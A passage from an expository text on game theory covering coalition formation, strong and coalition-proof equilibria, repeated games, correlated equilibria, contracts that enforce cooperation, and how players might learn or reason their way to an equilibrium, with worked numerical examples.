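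Strong players often do badly in coalition bargaining. Suppose three parties have 4, 3 and 2 of the nine seats in a council. Any two of them have a majority, so the three are interchangeable in the characteristic function. But the largest party may feel entitled to the largest share, so a partner would have to give up more to join with it. Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021), in *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, replicated an effect of this kind in a psychology laboratory and on two online platforms. Bargainers with more resources claimed more and were often left out. Weaker bargainers expected those claims and turned to each other from the start. In the random-proposer model, too, players who require a large share get left out. They require it because they are able to wait, whereas the stronger bargainers in these experiments claimed more because of a norm that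 shares should match resources.

Other researchers have asked people with no stake in the result to divide the money. In two crowdsourced experiments, d'Eon and Larson found that people's divisions were remarkably consistent. These divisions gave much more weight than the Shapley value does to what each player could earn alone. If Ann could earn $30 alone and nothing else changed, her Shapley value would rise by $10, and Ben's and Cara's would each fall by $5. Participants tended to give a player more than that for such an advantage. In earlier work that d'Eon and Larson discuss, de Clippel and Rozen found that people's divisions were a mixture of the Shapley value and an equal split.

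The evidence on public goods is closer to the theory. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* reports an experiment that compared several kinds of coalition with simple voluntary contributions. Only a few players joined a coalition when members had to take full account of the benefits to all the other members, as Ray and Vohra's regions do.

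## Making an efficient outcome hold without outside enforcement

If no court can enforce an efficient agreement, the agreement must be self-enforcing. A Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing in the sense that no player can gain by deviating alone. That may not be enough when players can talk, because two or more of them may agree to deviate together.

### Equilibria that no group would leave

In 1959, Aumann defined a strong equilibrium as a strategy profile in which no group of players can all gain by jointly changing their strategies while everyone else's stay the same. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) notes that Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the group has only one member.

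A strong equilibrium must also be weakly efficient, because the group that switches can include every player. If another outcome were better for everyone, they would all switch to it together. A strong equilibrium need not be fully efficient, because a switch that helps some members of the group and leaves the rest equally well off doesn't break the equilibrium.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium. Both players would gain by moving together from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but either would then gain by defecting alone. In the Stag Hunt, the only strong equilibrium is for both players to hunt stag. Both pure equilibria of Chicken are strong, because the driver who dares already gets 7, the highest payoff in the game.

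Even a unique and efficient Nash equilibrium may fail the test. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) gives an example in which three players each choose A or B.

| Players choosing B | Payoff to each who chooses A | Payoff to each who chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | – | 0 |

Each player does better with A than with B whatever the other two do, getting 8 instead of 1 if both choose A, 10 instead of 9 if only one does, and 1 instead of 0 if neither does. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for all three to choose A, which also gives the largest total payoff. But any two players who switch to B together get 9 each instead of 8, so the game has no strong equilibrium.

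### Equilibria that no group could reliably leave

Two players probably would not carry out that switch. Suppose Ann and Ben agree to choose B while Cara chooses A. If Ben keeps his word, Ann gets 10 by choosing A but only 9 by choosing B. Ben is in the same position, so their plan to break the original agreement would fail.

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, therefore count only group deviations that are themselves self-enforcing. Their concept is for players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot bind themselves. The definition builds up from small groups to large ones:

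1. For a single player, a strategy is coalition-proof if it is a best response to the others.
2. For a larger group, a profile is self-enforcing if the part played by every smaller subgroup is coalition-proof for that subgroup, given what everyone else does.
3. A self-enforcing profile is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing profile is better for every member of the group.

All three players choosing A is coalition-proof by this definition. With two players, a Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof exactly when no other Nash equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff. The Stag Hunt has one coalition-proof equilibrium, in which both players hunt stag.

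Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also coalition-proof, because a joint move to cooperation would not last. Bernheim and colleagues call coalition-proof agreements efficient only in comparison with other self-enforcing agreements. The definition assumes that a member who betrays a breakaway group does so alone or with others in that group, so it does not cover a case where Ann agrees with Ben to deviate and then plots against him with Cara, who is outside the group.

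### Groups of limited size

In a large population, an efficient outcome may only need to withstand joint deviations by small groups, since large groups are hard to organise. *Existence of Multilateral Nash Equilibria for Families of Games* (Blagojević and Schütte, 2026) defines a *k*-lateral equilibrium as a profile in which no joint change by any *k* players could raise the payoff of even one of them. This is a demanding condition, because a strong equilibrium only rules out changes that benefit every member of the group.

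They illustrate this with an election in which the voters are also the candidates, and each cares only about winning. Suppose there are five and all vote for the first. No two of them can change the result, so the profile is a 2-lateral equilibrium. It isn't a 3-lateral equilibrium, because three of them could elect one of themselves. It is still a strong equilibrium, because the other two would gain nothing from doing so.

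A smaller majority is easier to upset. If four vote for the first candidate and one votes for the fourth, no single voter can change the result. But if the fourth candidate and one other supporter of the first both switched their votes to the fourth, the fourth would win by three votes to two.

A game may have no equilibrium of this kind for groups of two or more. Blagojević and Schütte give the example of a version of Cournot's model in which two firms with different costs produce 80 and 30 units in the only Nash equilibrium. Each would earn more if the other produced less, so the equilibrium is not 2-lateral. For a family of games whose rules and payoffs vary with a parameter, such as a government's policy, they prove that at least one game has a *k*-lateral equilibrium under certain topological conditions. They also show that infinitely many three-player games in which each player has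 two strategies have a 2-lateral equilibrium.

The theorem is therefore more useful to someone who can choose the rules than to players who already face a particular game. Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma need to change the game, which they can do by repeating it, acting on a shared signal, or attaching payments to their choices.

### Repeating the game

Suppose two players expect to play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with no known last round, and each has a discount factor of *d*. They both cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect forever.

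A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*). A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least 1/2. Defecting later does not help, because the player faces the same comparison in every round. The threat is also credible, because once each player expects the other to defect forever, defecting is the best response in every round. The strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

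The discount factor has to reflect the chance that the relationship will end. If a player values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now, but there is only a 50% chance of a next round, the effective discount factor is 0.45 and cooperation fails.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists other conditions that make cooperation harder, and their effect can be calculated the same way. If each player learns of a defection one round late, a defector gets 5 twice before the other player retaliates. The condition becomes *d*² ≥ 1/2, so *d* must be at least 0.71. The threshold is the same if the players meet half as often but learn of defections without this delay.

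More players can also make cooperation harder. Suppose *n* identical firms share a monopoly profit by all charging the monopoly price. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes almost the whole profit once, after which competition drives everyone's profit to zero. A firm that keeps to the monopoly price earns 1/*n* of the monopoly profit every period, so the firms can sustain the price only if *d* is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This minimum is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten.

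In the basic model, a known last round rules out cooperation. Both players defect in the last round because no later rounds remain. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Small changes to the assumptions can restore cooperation. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that slight uncertainty about payoffs can sustain it for most of a long game, and Neyman showed in 1999 that it can survive if the players do not share exact knowledge of when the game will end.

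Permanent retaliation lowers players' payoffs if they sometimes misread each other. Suppose *d* is 0.9 and each round has a 5% chance of a false alarm that sets off the retaliation. Cooperating is still an equilibrium, but it is now worth the same as a steady payoff of about 2.4 per round, instead of 3.

Retaliation also hurts the player who carries it out. After a defection, both players get 1 per round when they could agree to start afresh and get 3. If they expect to forgive each other, the threat no longer deters anyone. Some games allow a punishment that the victim has no reason to forgive. In repeated Chicken, the drivers can agree to both yield, for 6 each, and that a driver who dares must yield to the other in every later round. The offender then gets 2 per round and the other driver gets 7, which is more than either got by cooperating. Each round of the punishment is a Nash equilibrium,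 and *d* only has to be at least 1/5 for the agreement to hold.

### The folk theorem and its drawback

Game theorists suspected in the 1950s that patient players could sustain cooperation by such threats. The result became known as the folk theorem because nobody knew who had first thought of it. According to the theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that meet two conditions. The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that the players could produce them by some pattern of play over time, and each player must get at least the lowest payoff that the others could force on that player.

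Aumann proved a general version in 1959 for players who care only about their average payoff over an infinite future. Friedman showed in 1971 that players who discount the future only slightly can sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than a pure equilibrium of the one-round game. In 1986, Fudenberg and Maskin proved broader results for subgame-perfect equilibria with discounting.

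In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always secure at least 1 by defecting, so any feasible pair of average payoffs in which both exceed 1 can be sustained. For example, the players could alternate between both cooperating and only the row player defecting, for averages of 4 and 1.5. The contract that tosses a coin between those two outcomes gives the same expected payoffs, but alternating doesn't need a court to enforce it.

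However, the same threats can also sustain inefficient outcomes. For example, players could settle into defecting in nine rounds out of ten and cooperating in the tenth, for an average of only 1.2 each. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, neither player gains by departing as long as *d* is at least 0.93. Defecting in every round is an equilibrium for any *d*. Repetition therefore allows an efficient outcome but does not make it likely, so the players still need some way to settle on a good equilibrium.

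Requiring a strong equilibrium of the repeated game removes much of the inefficiency. Aumann showed that the strong equilibrium payoffs are those in a version of the core, where no group can guarantee all its members more if everyone else acts against it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these are the efficient payoffs that give each player at least 1. Two players who could sign an enforceable contract might agree on exactly these payoffs.

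### Breaking one deal into many

Players with only one exchange to make can sometimes split it into a series of smaller ones, as the economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1956. If each side gives up a little at a time, either can stop when the other does, so neither ever has much to gain by cheating.

Mating pairs of black hamlets, coral reef fish that carry both eggs and sperm, take turns laying some of their eggs and fertilising their partner's. Eggs take more resources to produce than sperm, so a fish that laid all its eggs at once would risk its partner fertilising them and then leaving to fertilise another fish's eggs.

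Lockwood and Thomas showed in 2002 that two players can often provide much more of a public good by taking turns to contribute than by each contributing once. But these gradual contributions reach the fully efficient level only under strong additional assumptions, such as no discounting. This may help explain why disarmament and environmental cooperation are slow.

Repetition and gradual exchange work without an enforcer, so the game remains non-cooperative. The players do need reliable information about each other's past moves, and enough future business to make a good reputation worth keeping.

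### Acting on a shared signal

In a game played only once, a signal can help players avoid a bad combination of choices. Two drivers in Chicken could toss a coin to decide who yields. Each would then have an expected payoff of 4.5, and neither would gain by ignoring the coin. Aumann found in 1974 that the drivers can do better if each sees only part of the signal.

Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes in Chicken that avoid a crash, each with probability 1/3. The mediator then tells each driver only their own instruction.

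- A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other has heard "yield". Daring gives 7 and yielding gives 6, so the driver obeys.
- A driver who hears "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "dare". Yielding gives 4 on average (half of 6 plus half of 2), while daring gives 3.5 (half of 7 plus half of 0), so this driver obeys too.

Each driver's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, which is more than either the coin toss or the mixed equilibrium gives them. Aumann notes that no lottery over the game's Nash equilibria can give both drivers 5. Each driver must hear only their own instruction, because if both knew they had been told to yield, each would want to dare.

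A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over strategy profiles such that, if a mediator draws a profile from it and privately tells each player their part, no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' instructions are independent. The players can also do without a mediator. In *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, Forges and Ray (2024) recount Aumann's original example, in which a device picks A, B or C with equal probability. One player learns only whether it picked A, and the other only whether it picked C. In Chicken, the first driver could dare if the device picks A and the second if it picks C, with each yielding otherwise.

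To find the best signal that treats the drivers alike, let *p* be the probability of each outcome in which one driver dares, so that both yield with probability 1 − 2*p*. A driver who hears "yield" will obey if

6(1 − 2*p*) + 2*p* ≥ 7(1 − 2*p*),

which requires *p* to be at least 1/4. Each driver's expected payoff is 6 − 3*p*, so the best choice is *p* = 1/4. Both drivers then yield half the time and each expects 5.25. If the mediator recommended that both yield any more often, a driver who heard "yield" would be too confident that the other would yield and would dare instead. The signal therefore recovers part of the loss, but the drivers still fall short of the 6 they would get by always yielding.

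The conditions for obedience are linear inequalities in the probabilities, so an analyst can find the best correlated equilibrium by linear programming. This is much easier than finding all the Nash equilibria of a large game.

A signal cannot help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is better whatever a player hears. It also cannot help in two-player zero-sum games, where the players cannot both gain. Forges and Ray cite a proof by Liu that Cournot competition with linear demand and constant unit costs has no correlated equilibrium other than its Nash equilibrium. The two firms that each produce 30 units would therefore gain nothing from a mediator's advice.

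A correlated equilibrium requires a source that both players trust to draw signals fairly and to keep each player's signal private. Nobody has to force the players to follow their signals, so the game is still non-cooperative.

### Handing over the choice in advance

A mediator can achieve more if players can commit to following instructions before hearing them. Forges and Ray describe an example by Moulin and Vial.

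| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only correlated equilibrium, and so the only Nash equilibrium, is Top and Left, which gives each player 3. If a device picked one of the three outcomes on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, each with probability 1/3, each player would get 4 on average, but only if both followed its advice, and they would not always do so voluntarily. A row player told to play Bottom would know that the column player had been told to play Right, and would get 4 by playing Top but only 2 by playing Bottom.

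Each player can now either delegate the choice to the device or choose a strategy without seeing the draw. If the column player delegates, the row player expects 4 by delegating too and at most 8/3 by choosing for himself. Both therefore delegate willingly, and this arrangement is called a coarse correlated equilibrium. Joining is voluntary, but the game has become cooperative in the sense that the device must carry out the chosen actions even when a player would like to back out.

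### Promising to pay for cooperation

Players may be able to make binding promises about money even if nobody can force them to cooperate. In the following examples, payoffs are in dollars and each player cares only about their own money.

Andreoni and Varian proposed in 1999 that each player offer the other a reward for cooperating. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma promise to pay $2.50 if the other cooperates. A player gains $2 by defecting against a cooperator and $1 by defecting against a defector, but loses the $2.50 reward in either case. Both therefore cooperate, the two payments cancel out, and each player ends up with $3.

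The payments may not cancel out when one player has more to gain from defecting than the other. In a game that Fligler analyses, mutual cooperation gives the first player $7 and the second $5, but either can get $9 by defecting alone. The first player therefore has to offer the second more than $4 to cooperate, while the second has to offer the first only a little over $2. With offers of $4.50 and $2.50, both cooperate, and a net $2 goes to the second player, who had more to gain from defecting. The first player ends up with $5 and the second with $7.

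A deeper problem is that players choose their promises to benefit themselves. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that binding offers of side payments do not always lead to efficient outcomes, even when everyone has full information and contracts cost nothing to write. A player can use such offers to exploit the other player's behaviour as well as to reward it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, suppose the row player still offers $2.50 for cooperation, but the column player changes her offer. She will now pay him $5 if she cooperates, and $1.50 if he cooperates while she defects.

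| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 5.50, 0.50 | 1.50, 3.50 |
| **Row player defects** | 7.50, −2.50 | 1, 1 |

Her first promise makes cooperating so expensive for her that she is certain to defect. Her second gives him a reason to cooperate, since he then gets $1.50 instead of $1. She ends up with $3.50, more than the $3 from mutual cooperation, but the total falls from $6 to $5. The original pair of offers is therefore not an equilibrium if the players are free to make others.

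Someone must be able to verify the players' choices and enforce the payments, so the game is cooperative with respect to payments, but players still choose their actions freely. This arrangement suits cases where an enforcer can hold a deposit but cannot force anyone to act.

### Promising to pay for defection

Players can instead promise to pay a penalty if they defect, as Qin suggested in 2008. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma promises to pay the other a $2.50 penalty for defecting, cooperation is again the better choice whatever the other player does. Neither player pays when both cooperate, so the penalties do not change how the gains are divided.

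With three or more players, universal defection can remain an equilibrium despite the penalties, depending on who receives them. Fligler constructs a three-player dilemma in which each defector pays $2 to another player. If two players defect, they pay each other, and if all three defect, the payments go round in a circle. Full cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is universal defection, because a player who switched to cooperating would stop paying a penalty but would also stop receiving one.

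In another of his examples, full cooperation gives three players $7, $7 and $11, while defection by the first alone would give them $16, $5 and $3. To deter himself from defecting, the first player promises to pay the second $10 if he does. He would then keep only $6, so he has no reason to defect on his own. But the second player would have $15 and could bribe him with $4 of it to defect after all. They would end up with $10 and $11, both more than $7, while the third player would fall from $11 to $3.

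### Forfeits that nobody receives

Fligler's solution is a "losing contract", in which defectors give up part of their payoff and nobody else gets it. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the forfeit, like the court's fine, must exceed 2. If both players sign, neither forfeits anything.

He extends the idea to dilemmas with any number of players, each of whom may have several levels of cooperation. The main condition is that any two players face a Prisoner's Dilemma between themselves, whatever the others do. A player's forfeit for each step away from full cooperation must exceed the most the player could gain from that step. Full cooperation is then the only Nash equilibrium. It is also a strong equilibrium, even if members of a group can pay each other to deviate. If outside restrictions fix what some players do, both results still hold among the players who are free to choose.

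The payoffs determine how large the forfeits must be, so the players only have to decide whether to sign. If the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, nobody gains by refusing, as in the merger of three firms.

Outside such dilemmas, forfeits that deter individuals may not deter groups. In the three-player game with strategies A and B, the payoffs already include a forfeit of 2 for choosing B. Two players who choose B together would get 11 each without the forfeit and get 9 with it, which is still more than the 8 they get when all three choose A. Raising the forfeit to 4 would leave them with 7 and make the all-A outcome a strong equilibrium.

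A losing contract needs an enforcer who can detect defection and then collect or destroy the forfeit without letting any player keep it. This is difficult because, once somebody has defected, destroying the money benefits none of the players, and the defector would gladly pay the others to cancel the contract. If the enforcer would allow this, the forfeit becomes a payment between players again, and bribery is possible again.

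## Judging whether players will reach an equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone, but this does not explain how players reach one. Mailath (1998) asks whether people play a Nash equilibrium and, if there are several, which one they play. The second question matters less in the economics of competitive markets, where all equilibria usually share broad properties such as efficiency. The equilibria of a game can differ a great deal. In Chicken, for example, one equilibrium gives the first driver 7 and the second 2, and another reverses these payoffs.

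Players might reach an equilibrium by reasoning about the game, by agreeing beforehand on what to play, or by adjusting their behaviour over many rounds. An analyst who predicts an equilibrium should be able to say which of these the players can do.

### How far reasoning goes

In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently showed that players will use only rationalizable strategies if they are rational, know all the payoffs, and have common knowledge of both facts (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on). A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the others will do, where the belief gives weight only to strategies that are themselves best responses to beliefs of the same kind. With two players, the rationalizable strategies are exactly those that survive the repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies.

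In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only defecting is rationalizable. With Cournot's two firms, only an output of 30 is rationalizable, but adding a third identical firm changes this. If two rivals each produce 45, the price falls to the cost of production, and the third firm's best response is to produce nothing. Low outputs are therefore never eliminated, and every output from 0 to 45 is rationalizable, even though the only equilibrium has each firm producing 22.5.

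Every strategy in the Stag Hunt, Chicken and Matching Pennies is rationalizable. In the Stag Hunt, for example, one hunter may go for stag because he expects his partner to, and thinks she expects the same of him. She may go for hare because she expects him to, and thinks he expects the same of her. Their expectations are consistent with rationality, but they are wrong, and he gets a payoff of 0.

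### What players would have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what knowledge would be enough for players to reach a Nash equilibrium. In the simplest case, each player is rational, knows his own payoffs and knows what the others will do. Their choices then form a Nash equilibrium because each choice is a best response to the others.

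Players usually have only a probability estimate of what the others will do, which Aumann and Brandenburger call a conjecture. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures. Here, "knowing" something means giving it a probability of 1. Suppose one player, Colin, thinks that the other, Rowena, may choose a certain action. He knows her payoffs, her conjecture about him, and that she is rational, so that action must be a best response to her conjecture. The same reasoning applies to every action that either player thinks possible.

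The theorem does not require common knowledge of anything. This surprised many game theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger, who had both written that equilibrium required it. But the equilibrium is in what the players expect of each other, as in Aumann's interpretation of mixed strategies, so two drivers in Chicken who meet the theorem's conditions may still both dare.

Equilibrium requires much stronger assumptions when there are three or more players. Suppose Rowena and Colin play Matching Pennies while a third player, Matt, chooses between a safe payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if their coins match and nothing if they differ. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the safe payoff. But if Matt thinks each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, yet expects the two to match three times out of four, the bet is worth 2.25 to him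 and he takes it. All three players can be rational, their rationality and their beliefs about one another's choices can be common knowledge, and they can agree on the odds of each player's individual choices. Their beliefs are still not an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium the players randomise independently.

Aumann and Brandenburger exclude such cases by assuming that the players have a common prior, which means that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. If the players also know the payoffs and each other's rationality, and their conjectures are common knowledge, then any two players agree about what a third will do, and the shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger give examples showing that none of these conditions can be dropped.

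These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. But an analyst who expects players to reach one by reasoning has to defend them. Knowing another player's conjecture is a demanding condition, though Aumann and Brandenburger think it can be met. For example, a car buyer may know which statistics on customers' bargaining the dealer has seen, and so know what he expects of her. Common knowledge is harder to achieve, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes weaker versions for cases where the strict kind seems impossible.

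### Whether a promise is evidence

Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that talking before a game may reveal nothing about the players' intentions, even when they agree on an equilibrium that both prefer.

His example is the Stag Hunt with the payoffs used here. Suppose the two hunters promise each other to hunt stag. Each hunter wants his partner to believe him, whether or not he means to keep his promise, because he gains if she hunts stag. Her choice raises his payoff from 0 to 9 if he hunts stag too, and from 7 to 8 if he hunts hare. Since he would make the promise either way, hearing it gives her no reason to change her estimate of what he will do, and if she was too doubtful to hunt stag before they talked, she will still be too doubtful afterwards.

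The objection does not apply to every game. In the Battle of the Sexes, someone who says "I am going to the concert" wants the other person to believe it only if it is true. In Chicken, however, a driver wants the other to yield whether he plans to yield or to dare, so announcing that he will dare does not show that he will.

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) describes the replies to Aumann. Joseph Farrell argued in 1988 that Aumann is right if a hunter has already decided what to do when he speaks. But if he speaks first and decides afterwards, he has to consider how his partner will respond to what he said. If he thinks she believed his promise to hunt stag, his best choice is to keep it. Farrell and Matthew Rabin wrote in 1996 that they saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would work anyway. Charness considers both views internally consistent, because a promise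 is worth keeping only if people expect it to be believed.

Another reply is that people dislike lying. A hare hunter gains at most 1 by deceiving his partner, so if he would lose more than that through discomfort or damage to his reputation, only a sincere hunter will promise to hunt stag. In a model by Hurkens that Charness cites, even an arbitrarily small loss from lying is enough. Experiments by Clark and colleagues and by Charness suggest that the value of a promise depends on the payoffs and on whether the speaker has already chosen an action.

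### Choosing among several equilibria

Without a reliable promise, the hunters need some other reason to expect one equilibrium rather than the other. Harsanyi and Selten offered two criteria. Payoff dominance favours an equilibrium that is better for every player, which here is hunting stag. Risk dominance is based on how much a player loses by being wrong about what the other will do.

In a two-player game with two strategies each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. A hunter who deviates from the stag equilibrium loses 1 (9 − 8), and one who deviates from the hare equilibrium loses 7 (7 − 0). The products are 1 and 49, so hunting hare is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant strategy is also the one with the higher average payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either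 strategy. Hare averages 7.5 and stag 4.5.

The mixed equilibrium contains the same information, since its threshold of 7/8 means that a hunter does better by hunting stag only if the probability that his partner will do so is above 7/8. The criteria need not conflict. If a lone stag hunter got 6.5 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 1/3 and both criteria would favour stag. Players who want the better equilibrium may therefore get further by insuring each other against the loss from hunting stag alone than by emphasising the benefits of hunting it together.

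Harsanyi and Selten at first gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance. Harsanyi changed his mind after considering Aumann's example, and in 1995 he proposed using risk dominance alone. The argument for payoff dominance is that two rational players who can both see the best equilibrium would surely choose it, since both would be better off. That gives the pair a reason to act, but each player chooses only their own action.

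A different argument for risk dominance comes from populations whose members occasionally make mistakes. Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, showed in 1993 that in games like this one, if mistakes are rare, such a population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium in the very long run. Suppose 100 hunters meet at random and choose a best response to how the others behaved last time. If all of them hunt stag, 13 simultaneous mistakes are enough to make everyone switch to hare, but switching back takes 88.

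However, the very long run may be too long to matter. If each hunter errs independently 1% of the time, it would take roughly 30 billion rounds on average before 13 hunters err at once. Over any realistic period, a population that starts by hunting stag will keep doing so, and its history is a better guide to what it will do than either criterion.

Neither criterion distinguishes between the two pure equilibria of Chicken, because they are mirror images. To settle on one, the drivers would need something outside the payoffs, such as a rule that traffic from the left gives way. Schelling called a solution that stands out in this way a focal point.

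### Learning from experience

Players who meet repeatedly might reach an equilibrium without understanding the game. The simplest rule is to choose a best response to what the other player did last time. If Cournot's two firms take turns doing this and the first starts at 45, their outputs run 45, 22.5, 33.75, 28.1 and so on towards 30. The same rule can fail in Chicken if the drivers move at the same time. If both yield in one round, both dare in the next and both yield in the one after, and this cycle repeats forever.

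In fictitious play, each player chooses a best response to how often the other player has used each strategy so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games, the frequencies with which the players use their strategies approach an equilibrium under this rule. Shapley later found a two-player game with three strategies per player in which the frequencies cycle without settling.

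Even when the frequencies settle, the players may not be in equilibrium. Two drivers in Chicken who start with identical records will make the same choice as each other in every round. Each ends up yielding two thirds of the time, which is the equilibrium frequency, but because their choices match, they crash in a third of all rounds instead of a ninth. Each averages 4, when either could have averaged 4.67 by always yielding.

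That shortfall of 0.67 is the driver's regret, which measures how much better he would have done by playing the best single strategy throughout, given the other player's actual choices. Some learning rules drive average regret to zero whatever the opponent does, usually by gradually raising the probability of strategies that have done well. If every player uses such a rule, the frequencies of their joint choices approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which each player does at least as well by letting a shared device choose for them as by committing to any fixed strategy.

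This guarantee is real but weak. In Moulin and Vial's three-by-three game, players who cycled through the three outcomes on the diagonal would average 4 each and have no regret, although the only Nash equilibrium gives them 3. A stricter test is whether the row player would have gained by playing Top every time he played Bottom, and he would have. Rules that also eliminate this kind of regret lead to correlated equilibria, and the only one in that game is Top and Left.

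*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) points out that players' behaviour can vary wildly from day to day despite good averages. Even in zero-sum games, the strategies of players with vanishing regret may cycle or change chaotically.

### Why no rule works in every game

Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that uncoupled learning rules, in which a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs, cannot always lead to a Nash equilibrium. In So and Ma's summary, no uncoupled rule can converge to every Nash equilibrium in a way that withstands small disturbances. Most real learners are uncoupled, since people seldom know exactly what others want.

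Milionis and colleagues, whose theorem appeared in final form in 2023, dropped that restriction and allowed players to know everything about each other. The rule only has to be deterministic and continuous, and to depend on current strategies rather than past ones. They found a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which, under any such rule, play from some starting points never settles into the set of Nash equilibria.

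The reason is that the equilibria of this game form a six-sided closed loop, while the set of all mixed profiles is a solid shape without holes. A rule that carried every profile smoothly onto the loop would be like pulling a rubber disc onto its own rim without tearing it, which is impossible. Milionis and colleagues also found games in which no rule of this kind converges to the set of approximate equilibria, and such games have a positive probability of arising when payoffs are drawn at random. Their calculations cover approximations in which players can still gain up to about 9% of the range of payoffs by changing strategy.

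*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) explains that the exact version of the theorem is limited because it relies on a degenerate game, meaning one with coincidental ties in its payoffs, and on a demanding definition of convergence. In games without such ties, a rule that picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it does converge. But this rule does not explain learning, because the players have to know the equilibrium before they start.

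In 2006, Hart and Mas-Colell also described an uncoupled rule that almost certainly leads players to an approximate equilibrium, because dissatisfied players keep experimenting at random. They are in effect searching the whole game, which can take a very long time if the game is large.

### Which mixed equilibria players can learn

These results don't rule out learning some equilibria in some games. Strict equilibria are easy to learn because a player who strays slightly from one has a definite reason to return. But they may be inefficient, so learning can lead players to mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. By contrast, So and Ma found in 2025 that the mixed equilibria players can robustly learn satisfy a form of Pareto optimality.

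Their main theorem covers games with any finite number of players and equilibria in which every pure strategy has positive probability. It requires the equilibrium to be locally uniformly stable. To test this, one forms a matrix of how the benefit of each small change in a player's strategy varies with the other players' strategies. One then multiplies each player's part of the matrix by a positive-definite matrix, to allow for the many ways a player might seek a higher payoff. The equilibrium is locally uniformly stable if the eigenvalues are purely imaginary for every choice of positive-definite matrices, both at the equilibrium and at every profile near it. Roughly, this means that players who start near the equilibrium would circle it without converging to it or moving far away.

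So and Ma conclude that such an equilibrium is locally strategically Pareto optimal. This means that no nearby strategy profile makes every player better off, after subtracting from each player's payoff what that player would have got by keeping their equilibrium strategy while the others changed theirs. The subtraction removes the part of the payoff that the player cannot influence.

The theorem is easy to verify for two players with two strategies each. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts by which the players' probabilities differ from their equilibrium values. After the subtraction, the payoffs are *axy* and *bxy* for some constants *a* and *b*. If *a* and *b* have opposite signs, the eigenvalues are imaginary, and whatever helps one player hurts the other. If they have the same sign, the players can both gain by moving, and the equilibrium is unstable.

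In Chicken, both constants are −3, so the drivers gain if one yields more often and the other less. Two drivers who keep meeting will therefore drift away from the mixed equilibrium, towards one daring and the other yielding. In a single large population, where every driver copies from the same pool, *x* and *y* must be equal. Each driver's payoff is then −3*x*², so that population stays at the mixed equilibrium.

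In the version of Matching Pennies where the row player wins 3 for two heads, the constants are 6 and −4, so the equilibrium passes the test. Yet, as calculated earlier, both players would do better if they showed heads 60% and 40% of the time respectively. This shows that So and Ma's property is weaker than ordinary Pareto efficiency. It rules out joint improvements that the players could find by each following his own incentives, but allows those that each player gets from the other's change of strategy.

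The learning theorem covers players who move in small steps towards a smoothed best response, which favours better strategies without always choosing the best one. If they start near a locally uniformly stable equilibrium and their steps are small enough, they converge to a close approximation of it. If the eigenvalue condition fails at the equilibrium itself, at least one learning rule in this family never settles there. So and Ma extend the analysis to equilibria in which some strategies are unused, provided every unused strategy does strictly worse.

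### How hard an equilibrium is to compute

If even a fast computer could not find an equilibrium of a large game, it would be odd to assume that the players have found one. The theory of computation makes this concern precise.

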